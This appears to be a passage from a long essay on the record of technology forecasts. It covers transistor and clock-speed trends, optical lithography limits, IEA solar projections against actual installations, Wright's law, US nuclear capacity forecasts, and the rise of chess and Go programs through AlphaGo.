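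Extra transistors do not automatically make a program run faster. Gelsinger cited a rule of thumb from Intel's Fred Pollack that a processor with twice the area delivers only about 1.4 times the performance. Two smaller processors can deliver nearly twice the performance of one, but only on work that splits into parts. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. Forecasters could therefore have relied on the transistor trend after 2004 for graphics and neural network training, which split up very well, but not for ordinary single-threaded software.

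Clock speed was also only a proxy for what people wanted from computers. Bekker (2000), in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*, reported Intel's view that 10 GHz chips would make real-time voice translation possible. The clock speed forecast failed, but parallel hardware and better software now let phones translate speech in real time with processors that run below 5 GHz.

### Optical lithography: predicted limits that did not hold

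Chipmakers print transistors by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Experts began predicting the end of this method, called optical lithography, in the 1970s. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (working paper 1994, article 1995), Rebecca Henderson examined why they kept being wrong. She interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and reconstructed the calculations behind the forecasts.

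The experts started from a standard formula in optics:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can take in, and k₁ covers everything else, including the quality of the coating. In the late 1970s experts took k₁ to be 1, the largest usable aperture to be 0.167, and the shortest practical wavelength to be 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). With these values, the formula gives a limit of 1.44 microns. The experts expected X-rays or electron beams, which have far shorter wavelengths, to take over before the end of the 1980s.

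The figure of 0.167 was also calculated, from the depth of focus, which is the range of distances over which the image stays sharp. This depth equals 0.5 × wavelength ÷ aperture², so it shrinks as the lens gets wider. Manufacturers wanted it to be at least three times the smallest feature size. With k₁ at 1, the ratio of depth to feature size is 0.5 ÷ aperture, which is at least 3 only if the aperture is no more than 0.167.

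The optics was correct, but several of the numbers were based on how factories worked at the time. The dominant machines used mirrors, which were hard to build with a larger aperture. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and Nikon and Canon then improved those lenses far beyond what experts had thought possible. Chipmakers learned to hold wafers in focus so precisely that they could accept a ratio of 1 instead of 3, which allowed apertures of 0.5. Better coatings and process control lowered k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With an aperture and k₁ of 0.5, the same formula and wavelength give 0.24 microns, a sixth of the supposed limit.

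Experts replaced the old limit with new ones. When Henderson wrote, industry experts put the limit at about 0.2 microns, which at the pace of the time gave optical lithography three or four more years at the leading edge. A few years later, Byte's *Limits of Computing* (1997) put it at about 0.1 microns. By the late 2000s, chipmakers were printing features of about 0.04 microns with ultraviolet light, helped by a film of water between lens and wafer that raised the numerical aperture to 1.35. They then exposed each chip layer several times to print even finer patterns. A successor, extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 0.0135 microns, entered mass production only around 2019, three decades after the date experts had first set for the end of optical lithography.

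Engineers designed the first machines for X-ray lithography, a rival to optical lithography, to make features of 1 to 1.5 microns, which would have beaten the predicted optical limit. By 1994 the machines had to reach 0.1 microns to be worth buying, and IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Henderson adds that such forecasts can be self-fulfilling, because a company that believes a technology is finished stops investing in it. Optical lithography avoided this because enough lens makers and chipmakers kept working on it.

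Lithography did have a real limit for a single exposure, because k₁ cannot go below 0.25. With the best water-immersion lenses, that limit is about 0.036 microns, one-fortieth of what experts calculated in the 1970s. The leakage argument against faster clocks was better because it relied on a quantity that nature fixes at a given temperature and that engineers could not change in an ordinary silicon transistor. The supposed limit in lithography was a product of three numbers, all of which engineers later improved. This distinction is easier to draw in hindsight, though, since the gate insulator also looked like a hard limit in 2001, and a change of material removed it.

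### The rising cost of each doubling

Keeping Moore's law going took more and more research. Much of the progress came from better lithography, along with new materials and, from 2012, transistors whose gates wrap around a raised fin of silicon to reduce leakage. The roadmap also helped, because hundreds of suppliers could use it to see what the industry would need and when.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated how much research effort had grown while transistor counts kept rising. They assumed that the counts had doubled every two years since 1971. They added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of American men with a college degree to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher's contribution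 to the growth rate fell by the same factor, or about 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version published in 2020.

The estimated increase in research depends on which spending is included. When the economists counted each firm's spending in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, the increase was eightfold. A broader count gave a 26-fold increase. Counting Intel alone gave a 347-fold increase, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research. If the data miss more of the early spending than of the recent spending, the true increase is smaller than estimated. Any slowdown in Moore's law before 2014 would mean that research productivity fell further than estimated.

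Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". A chip in the 2010s had millions of times as many transistors as one in the early 1970s, so its next doubling added far more of them. There was never any reason to expect a constant number of researchers to produce constant percentage growth. This is a fair criticism of the economic models that the article set out to test, but it makes no difference to a forecaster extending the line, because the line was exponential only while the research effort grew.

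An 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years means that each doubling of transistor counts took about 14% more research than the one before. If the industry had stopped adding researchers in 2014 and this pattern had continued, the next doubling would have taken 2.3 years instead of 2, the fifth almost 4, and the tenth nearly 8. Progress would have slowed without reaching any physical limit. Forecasters could not have seen this slowdown in a chart of transistor counts up to 2014, so they would also have needed to forecast research budgets.

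Moore's law required more research, but more research was not enough to keep every measure of chips improving. The industry's research effort kept growing after 2004, while clock speed barely rose. Research spending also cannot grow faster than the rest of the economy forever. In 2001 Gelsinger put the cost of a modern chip factory at well over $2 billion, and the ITRS contributors wrote that most people in the industry found it difficult to imagine affording another 15 years of such increases. The industry did afford them, because chip sales kept growing and fewer companies tried to keep up. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors, and a leading-edge factory costs around $20 billion.

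## Solar power: growth that forecasters kept expecting to slow

Lithography experts kept predicting the end of a method that chipmakers went on improving for decades. Energy analysts made a similar mistake with solar photovoltaic panels. Their mistake is easier to measure because they all forecast the same published number, the solar capacity the world adds each year, in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor, although panels reach their rated output only in strong sunshine.

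The best-known projections come from the annual *World Energy Outlook* of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the solar projections from successive Outlooks against actual installations. The line for installations curves steeply upwards. Each projection starts near what was then the latest point on that line, then runs almost flat or slopes down. 24/7 Wall St. (2017) quotes Hoekstra's complaint that every Outlook since 2002 had assumed solar "would hardly grow or even contract".

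### Projected and actual additions

| Year of IEA projection | Projected yearly additions (GW) | Actual additions (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Average of 22 until 2035 | 40 in 2014 |
| 2015 | Below the 2013 level of just under 40, for decades | 97 in 2017 |
| Early 2016 | About 50, declining from 2017 | 97 in 2017 |
| 2018 | Falling to about 90 by 2035 | 634 in 2025 |
| 2026 | 547 in 2026, 632 in 2030 | Not yet known |

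The 2012 Outlook's central scenario had the world's total solar capacity reaching about 600 GW in 2035, but it reached that level around the end of 2019. The 2015 projection was already too low when it appeared. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reported that analysts expected 55 to 60 GW of new solar that year. ScienceAlert reported the projection from early 2016, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* reported the one from 2018. By 2025 the world was adding seven times as much solar as the 2018 Outlook had projected for 2035.

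Commercial forecasters did little better. According to PV Tech, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected in 2019 that yearly additions would top out at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. Figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe imply that the world added about 590 GW in 2024.

The IEA first estimated that 605 GW of solar capacity was added in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and now puts the figure at 634 GW. Jäger-Waldau's *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) puts it at 697 GW. Jäger-Waldau explains that some countries report the capacity of the panels, while others report the capacity of the grid connection, which can be half as large.

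For 2026, some forecasters predicted too much new solar capacity rather than too little. In August the research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) still expected 649 GW, almost as much as the 655 GW it counted for 2025. By 30 November it had cut its forecast to 556 GW, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). China accounts for about 73% of that cut. In June 2025 its government replaced fixed payments for new solar farms with competitive auctions, and midday electricity prices have collapsed in provinces with a lot of solar. The IEA expects 547 GW, which would be the first fall in over a decade, as Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. BNEF's analysts called 2026 "the year when the forecasts turn out to have been too optimistic", after nearly two decades of underestimates. S&P Global did predict the fall, and Kumar's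 *Global Solar Additions Set for First Decline in 2026* reports that it named grid bottlenecks as a central constraint.

The IEA's latest projection is nearly flat again, with 3,600 GW of new solar from 2026 to 2031, or about 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). Hoekstra's chart gives reason to doubt another flat projection, but this time installations are falling, and BNEF forecasts a similar 658 GW for 2030.

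### How the IEA made its projections

Hoekstra's chart uses the IEA's central scenario, then called the New Policies Scenario, which projects what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had already adopted or announced. Koomey observes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA raised the starting point every year to match the latest data but never seemed to adjust the trend that followed. Fatih Birol, the IEA's director, said in 2015 that the projections reflected the government support in place on the day the agency made them.

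Government targets were a poor guide to solar growth because governments kept raising them. In 2008 China set a target of 1.8 GW of solar by 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised this to 105 GW, according to the IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, an essay that followed the 2018 Outlook. The IEA also calculated there that the combined ambitions of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year, less than the world had just installed. As panels got cheaper, governments could afford to aim higher, but a scenario that holds policy fixed leaves out that response.

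The IEA also expected solar to lose value as it spread. Panels in the same region generate at about the same time, so each new solar farm lowers the midday price that all of them earn. In the IEA's model of India, solar power became cheaper to produce than coal power by 2025. But after 2030, with solar supplying more than 10% of electricity, it became less competitive even though its costs were still falling. Growth in wind power had already slowed despite falling costs, with yearly additions dropping from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017.

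The essay includes the exponential forecast that the IEA rejected. Yearly solar additions had grown by 27% a year over the previous five years. At that rate, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. The IEA pointed out that the 2030 figure was more than six times the total capacity of all power plants built in 2015. The same growth rate gives 656 GW for 2025, almost exactly BNEF's count. The match is partly luck, since additions were well below the forecast in 2020 and above it in 2023 and 2024. For 2026 the forecast is 834 GW, and the world will probably install about a third less.

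BNEF blames the 2026 fall on low prices for solar power when the sun is shining and on growing curtailment, the switching off of solar farms when the grid cannot use their power. The IEA was right that low prices could limit growth, but it expected additions to level off at around 100 GW a year, and they went on to exceed 600 GW.

### Is a scenario a forecast?

The IEA's standard reply to its critics is that it was not forecasting. Its *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020) gives "None of them" as the answer to which scenario shows what will happen, and adds that the Outlook "is not, and has never been, a forecast". Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* quotes a similar disclaimer from the 2024 edition.

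The reply has some merit. A claim about what will happen if policies stay the same is not false just because the policies changed, and it helps a minister judge whether current policies are enough. Hoekstra's chart cannot show how much of the gap came from new policies and how much from bad modelling.

But some of the IEA's errors had nothing to do with policy. The Energy Watch Group, a German-led campaign organisation, complained that solar investment costs had already reached the level in 2015 that the Outlook assumed for 2025 to 2040, according to pv magazine (2015). Lopez and colleagues (2025) reviewed every Outlook from 1993 to 2022. According to pv magazine, they found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar were far too low even in the most ambitious scenarios. Those scenarios assumed much stronger policies, so the assumption that policy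 would stay fixed cannot explain their errors.

The IEA also publishes market reports that it calls forecasts, and these were too low as well. In May 2021 it raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% after only six months, as Evans (2021) reported in *‘Exceptional new normal’*. Pielke, in *Hits and Misses*, accepts that scenarios are not forecasts but argues that they must be plausible to be useful in practice. A central scenario that errs in the same direction for well over a decade fails that test. The distinction between scenarios and forecasts therefore excuses any single IEA projection, but it does not excuse repeating the same shape after each one had failed.

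### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found similar patterns in the costs of many products, and call the relationship Wright's law:

cost = cost of first unit × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, a reasonable round figure for solar panels, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, and ten doublings cut it by 89%.

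Under Wright's law, costs fall faster when cumulative production doubles faster. The world's solar capacity tripled in the four years to early 2026, according to PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*, or doubled about every two and a half years. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, that pace lowers them by 8% to 9% a year. If the world now adds a steady 600 GW a year to the 2,950 GW it had at the end of 2025, the next doubling will take about five years, slowing the fall in costs to 4% to 5% a year, and the one after that will take about ten years.

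Falling costs also bring in new buyers, whose purchases add to cumulative production and so lower costs again. This feedback helps explain why solar grew so fast for so long, but it does not guarantee exponential growth. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, they fall about 0.32% for each 1% increase in it. If yearly sales depend only on cost, production then grows exponentially only if each 1% fall in cost raises yearly sales by about 3.1% (1 ÷ 0.32). If buyers respond less strongly, sales still rise, but by a smaller percentage each year. For solar, government subsidies supplied much of the extra demand needed for exponential growth.

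The law may also fit only one part of a product. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, collected cost data from more than 60 countries. They found that the cost of solar panels and the cost of everything else in a solar installation had each fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines had become 4% cheaper each year, but the cost of installing and connecting them had not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap the turbines become.

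It is hard to show that production causes the savings, because when production grows exponentially, Wright's law gives nearly the same forecasts as a fixed annual percentage fall in cost. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the two methods were roughly tied in tests on past data. Their forecasts diverge only once production growth slows, as it now has for solar.

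### Cost forecasts with error ranges

In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way and three colleagues, including Farmer, used Wright's law to forecast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and hydrogen equipment. They modeled each cost as following the law, with random shocks whose size they estimated from past data. Each forecast was therefore a range of costs with probabilities, and the range widened with time.

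Way and colleagues also examined 2,905 projections by energy models of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but actual costs fell by 15% a year. Using their own cost forecasts, they concluded that replacing most fossil fuels within about 25 years would probably save trillions of dollars. Their fast scenario assumed that solar, wind and batteries would keep growing at their recent exponential rates for about another decade before levelling off.

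Solar costs have so far kept falling much as that method would suggest, though four years is a short test. Jäger-Waldau reports that the average cost of solar electricity rose temporarily in 2021 and 2022, then fell to $36 per megawatt-hour by the end of 2025, and to under $30 in China. In 2025 the world spent 11.5% less on solar than the year before and installed 15% more, so average spending per gigawatt fell by 23%. Some of that fall may not last, because a glut can push prices down faster than costs, and factories could make over 1,600 GW of panels a year, more than twice what the world installed.

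An earlier forecast from the same research group has also held up. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as they had in 2013, when the price was $0.82 per watt. By autumn 2026 panels cost about €0.11 per watt in Europe and $0.385 per watt in the United States, where buyers faced new import restrictions.

The trend in deployment has held up less well than the cost forecasts. If BNEF's forecast is right, total solar capacity will grow by about 19% in 2026, compared with an average of 32% a year over the previous four years. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculated that exponential growth must slow before about 2036, because if it continued, solar and wind would by then supply all the world's useful energy. They expect solar power to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs keep falling at the historical rate. With Wright's law and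 the slower deployment in Way and colleagues' scenarios, the figure is $12 to $15. Slower growth affects the cost forecast much less than it affects a forecast of yearly installations.

### The forecast of 850 gigawatts of nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, made the opposite error in the same industry.

| Forecast made in | Year forecast | Forecast US nuclear capacity (GW) | Actual (GW) |
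|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1980 | 40 | 52 |
| 1970 | 1980 | About 150 | 52 |
| 1974, low case | 1985 | 230 | 79 |
| 1974, low case | 2000 | 850 | 98 |
| 1975 | 2000 | 625 | 98 |

The 1974 and 1975 forecasts appear in a report by ORNL, the government's Oak Ridge laboratory. The AEC's low case for 2000 was equivalent to about 775 reactors of the average size then on order, but the country had only 104 reactors in 2000. The low case also exceeded the total capacity of all American power stations in 2000, about 810 GW.

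The AEC had raised its forecasts as orders increased. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, forecasts of US nuclear capacity in 1980 almost quadrupled between 1962 and 1970, then fell 30% by 1974. The original forecast was the most accurate. Like Intel with clock speed, the AEC made bolder forecasts shortly before the trend broke.

The break began when growth in electricity demand slowed. *Electric Utilities*, a chapter in the papers of the Ford administration, records that consumption had grown by 7% a year for most of the postwar period, while prices fell steadily. At that rate, demand would have grown nearly sixfold between 1974 and 2000, but it only about doubled. After the 1973 oil shock, electricity prices rose sharply and utilities no longer needed so many new plants. By September 1974 they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to Davis (2019), in *Nuclear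 Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, so the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cannot have started the decline.

Slower demand explains only part of the shortfall. Demand in 2000 was only about a third of the expected level, but nuclear power would still have reached nearly 300 GW if it had won the market share that the AEC expected. Reactors also became more expensive. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled, and that official and industry forecasts of that cost were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Utilities had underestimated how much work it would take to meet safety and quality standards, and long delays added interest costs.

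### What set solar apart from nuclear

Solar and nuclear power differed most clearly in their cost data. By 2015 analysts had more than three decades of measured prices for solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Utilities ordered reactors before anyone had comparable data. Resources, a magazine from the research institute Resources for the Future, said in the 1960s that the orders rested on "the calculated expectation, not the accomplished demonstration, of competitiveness". Up to 1970, complete cost figures existed for only five large plants, and the first statistical analysis of nuclear costs appeared in 1974. An analyst in 1972 could not have known that costs would triple, but could have seen that nobody had yet shown them falling.

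Reactors also take so long to build that utilities ordered far more capacity than they had experience operating. In March 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission counted 26 GW of licensed reactors and another 171 GW, more than six times as much, under construction or on order. Solar manufacturers make millions of identical panels and can correct a mistake in the next batch, and developers can build a large solar farm in a year or two.

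Solar also had more room to grow than nuclear power. It supplied about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015, so it could expand for years by taking sales from other sources, even if total demand stood still. The AEC's forecast depended on demand continuing to double every decade. That assumption was easy to check at the time because demand could be studied separately from reactors.

These differences were good reasons to expect solar to outgrow the IEA's projections, but they didn't show how long the growth would last. Wind turbines were also getting cheaper and were quick to install, yet annual wind additions fell for two years after 2015 before rising again. Solar also depended heavily on China, which accounted for 75% of the growth in solar deployment in the five years to 2017, so the IEA had reason to worry about a change in Chinese policy. When Beijing did change its policy in 2025,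 the world was already adding more than six times as much solar a year as in 2017.

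## Chess and Go: a steady climb and a sudden jump

Chess and Go each have a rating scale that covers both people and machines, so anyone can measure the gap between them. Chess programs improved fairly steadily for thirty years, and one beat the world champion in 1997, about when a straight-line projection would have predicted. Go programs improved in bursts. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, when some experts thought such a win was still years away.

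### The Elo rating

Chess federations rate players with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. It turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player 100 points ahead should score 64%, one 200 points ahead 76%, and one 400 points ahead 91%. After each game the federation adjusts both ratings slightly to fit the result better. Only differences matter, so ratings are comparable only within a group of players who have faced each other, directly or through common opponents. As a rough guide, Katja Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* cites 800 for a beginner, 1,500 for an average player and 2,200 for a professional. World champions have mostly been between 2,700 and 2,900.

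Match results are a poor guide to how fast a program is catching up. A program that starts 800 Elo points behind the champion and gains 40 points a year should score 1% against the champion at the start, 9% after ten years, 50% after twenty and 91% after thirty. Someone who watched only the matches would see the program lose almost every game for ten years, even though it closed half the gap in that time.

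### Chess ratings from 1967 to 1997

| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack | 1,500 |
| About 1980 | Best programs of the time | 2,000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,250 |
| 1988 | Best programs of the time | 2,540 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue (lost to Kasparov 4–2) | 2,655 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue (beat Kasparov 3½–2½) | 2,850 |

The last two figures are the ratings that would have predicted IBM's results against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Each is based on six games, and the earlier ratings come from the American federation, whose ratings ran somewhat higher than the international ones. Even so, the average gain of 45 points a year is close to other estimates. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimates a gain of around 50 points a year over four decades.

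Ratings rose in a straight line because computers got exponentially faster. A chess program examines its possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. Grace cites an estimate that looking one level deeper requires a computer about six times as fast. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of Belle against each other and found that each extra level was worth about 200 points to programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less to stronger ones. If computer speed doubles every two years, a program gains a level about every five years, or 40 points a year. At 100 points a level, a common estimate for master-level programs, it gains only 20 points a year. Better software had to supply the rest of the improvement, which fits Grace's rough estimate that hardware accounted for half of all progress.

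*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) reports the same relationship in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields, and steady gains required exponential growth in it. A forecaster who extended the chess trend was therefore also assuming that computers would keep getting faster.

### Simon and Newell, Levy, and the straight line

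In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the lecture. They based the forecast on recent programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", but had no measurements of that speed. They credited several programs with "the rudiments of chess". If those programs played like beginners, reaching champion level in ten years required a gain of about 1,900 rating points, or 190 a year. Programs improved at about a quarter of that rate.

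The chess champion lost to a computer after forty years instead of the predicted ten. In a 1998 email to the philosopher William Rapaport, Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon 1998). In the 1960s he defended the date by saying he had assumed that more researchers would work on chess than did. That may be true, but the published forecast did not include the number of researchers required, so nobody can test his explanation.

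At a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet £500 that it would not (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Levy won the bet in August 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, 3½–1½.

Levy had gone further in 1973. In a passage that PaperBackSwap reproduces, he cited a "lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades" and speculated that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000. He wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. His complaint was reasonable, but programs could gain hundreds of rating points by running familiar methods on faster machines. By 1988 the best programs were about 100 points above Levy's rating of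 2,440, and in 1989 he lost to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue.

A straight line would have predicted better than either forecast, though nobody could have drawn one in 1957 and hardly anyone could have in 1968. By about 1980, programs had gained about 500 points in 13 years, or 38 a year. They were 440 points behind Levy, so at that rate they would catch him in 1991 or 1992. They were about 725 points behind the world champion, Anatoly Karpov, and would catch the best humans around 2000 if those players improved by 2 points a year. Yet according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top human.

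L. Stephen Coles published such a calculation in 1994, in Dr. Dobb's *Computer Chess*. In it, machines gained 40 rating points a year and humans gained 2, so the lines met in 1997 at about 2,820. Coles warned that the machclines' line might bend into an S-curve, since each extra level of search helped stronger programs less. Coles also suggested that the crossing might come as early as 1994, because IBM was planning a machine with 1,000 processors and a speculative rating of 3,400. That machine was late and much weaker than planned, so the simple extrapolation was more accurate than the forecast based on inside information about the hardware.

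Hitting the exact year took some luck, because Kasparov resigned one of the 1997 games in a position that analysts later thought was drawn, and a draw there would have tied the match. Champions also drew matches against commercial programs in 2002 and 2003. Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, then beat Vladimir Kramnik in 2006. A fair crossing date for chess is between 1997 and 2006, depending on how much hardware the machine may use.

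Chess programs' rate of improvement did not change noticeably as they passed the human champion. The best program on the Swedish computer chess list had reached a rating of 3,558 by July 2020. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for jumps between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of normal progress and found none. The largest jump, worth four years of progress, came in 2008, when the list's organisers switched to faster computers at about the same time as a strong new program took the lead.

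### Go before AlphaGo

Go players measure strength in handicap stones. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and one amateur rank is worth about one stone. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. Professionals have their own dan ranks, which are much closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts everyone on the amateur scale by counting a 1-dan professional as 6⅓ dan and a 9-dan professional as 9 dan. It counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½ ranks. A program that, given four stones, beats a 9-dan professional therefore plays at about 9 − 3½ = 5½ dan.

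| Date | Human opponent | Handicap | Result | Implied rank of program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Amateur 6 dans | 11 stones | HandTalk won two of three | 6 kyu |
| August 2008 | 8-dan professional | 9 stones | MoGo won | 1 kyu |
| July 2010 | 4-dan professional | 6 stones | Zen won | 2 dan |
| August 2011 | 6-dan professional | 5 stones | Zen won | 3½ dan |
| March 2012 | 9-dan professional | 4 stones | Zen won | 5½ dan |
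| March 2014 | 9-dan professional | 4 stones | Crazy Stone won, Zen lost | 5½ dan |
| March 2015 | 9-dan professional | 4 stones | DolBaram won | 5½ dan |
| March 2015 | 9-dan professional | 3 stones | Crazy Stone lost | Below 6½ dan |

Most of these results come from the list of matches at computer-go.info. A single game can misstate a program's strength by a stone or two, but the overall pattern is clear. Programs gained about half a stone a year from 1997 to 2008, about one and a half stones a year until 2012, and then nothing measurable for three years. Grace's estimate of one stone a year for three decades is an average over periods like these.

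The fast period in Go came after programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. Go offers about 200 possible moves a turn, against 37 in chess, and programmers had not been able to write a good formula for judging who was ahead. With the new method, a program plays thousands of partly random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each first move leads to a win. It spends more time on the moves that are doing well, while still trying some it has hardly explored, and gradually builds a tree of promising moves and replies. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) describes how programs rose from weak kyu level to strong amateur dan level on the full board. The method also let Go programs benefit from faster computers again, which they had hardly done since about 2000.

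### When Go programs were due to overtake professionals

The forecast depended on which years of data the forecaster used. In March 2012 the best programs were about 3½ stones behind a 9-dan professional, so at one stone a year they would have caught up in autumn 2015. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, had extended the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would catch up in four years. By March 2015 the gap was still 3½ stones. At the long-run rate, programs would now catch up in late 2018, but at the rate since 2012 they never would. Matching the very best players, who were somewhat stronger than the veteran 9-dans in these exhibitions, would take perhaps another year beyond the long-run forecast.

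Expert opinion ranged more widely. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed ten. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose team had just essentially solved a form of poker, said it would take at most five. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, written before AlphaGo and drawing on Grace's data, called Go programs "not yet superhuman, but getting close". Nobody seems to have surveyed experts systematically, so the common claim that they expected another decade is based on a few remarks.

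### AlphaGo's matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0 without a handicap. DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016. AlphaGo still used Monte Carlo tree search, but two kinds of neural network guided the search. A policy network, trained first on human games, suggested which moves to consider. A value network, trained on games that the system played against itself, estimated who was winning.

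One expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) thought that superhuman play was within reach, but noted that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, had not beaten the best human player in its game. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat him 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0.

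### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

AlphaGo looks like a break from the trend when compared with other Go programs. DeepMind reported in *Nature* that AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against them. DeepMind rated that version at 2,890, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone, and called the victory over Fan Hui a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away. On the handicap scale, the best programs went from 5½ dan to at least 9 dan in a year, after three years without measurable progress.

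Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argued in early 2016 that this comparison mixed unlike projects, because earlier Go programs were mostly the work of one or two people with modest computers, while AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, a large collection of human games and far more hardware. The version that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. DeepMind's tests showed that hardware alone could raise AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. Brundage added that the rival programs in the paper were out of date, because Zen and Facebook's darkforest had gained several ranks in the preceding months by adding neural networks. After allowing for all this, he thought it unclear whether AlphaGo had departed from the trend at all. srconstantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, likewise found that AlphaGo was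 clearly better than its predecessors but used much more hardware and data.

Hardware can explain only part of the jump. Moving from the single machine to the cluster that beat Fan Hui meant about 25 times as many processors, and it added 250 points. The single machine was already 960 points ahead of Crazy Stone. In Grace's data, each doubling of computing power was worth around 100 points to a Go program, and less as the doublings went on. At that rate Crazy Stone would have needed nearly ten doublings, or almost 800 times the computing power, to catch up. Earlier programs had also tried large machines. In 2010 MoGo ran on 512 cores of a supercomputer and still took seven stones to beat a 5-dan professional. (Ratings based on games between programs may exaggerate differences in strength against people, so the 960 points are best treated as approximate.)

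Zen is a useful check because it never had anything like DeepMind's hardware. In March 2015 Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional, beat Crazy Stone despite giving it three stones. In November 2016 Cho played Zen without a handicap and won only 2–1, with Zen running on one server with four graphics cards. Shortly before that match, the professional Michael Redmond told the American Go E-Journal, in *Computer Go/AI*, that Zen seemed to have "reached pro level". By then Zen's programmers had read DeepMind's paper and gained a corporate sponsor. New methods and extra effort were therefore enough to bring a program close to the top professionals without a giant cluster to play on.

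DeepMind's 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, further weakens the hardware explanation. It learned without any human games and won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee, using about a twelfth as many of Google's specialised chips during play. However, training it took a great deal of computing.

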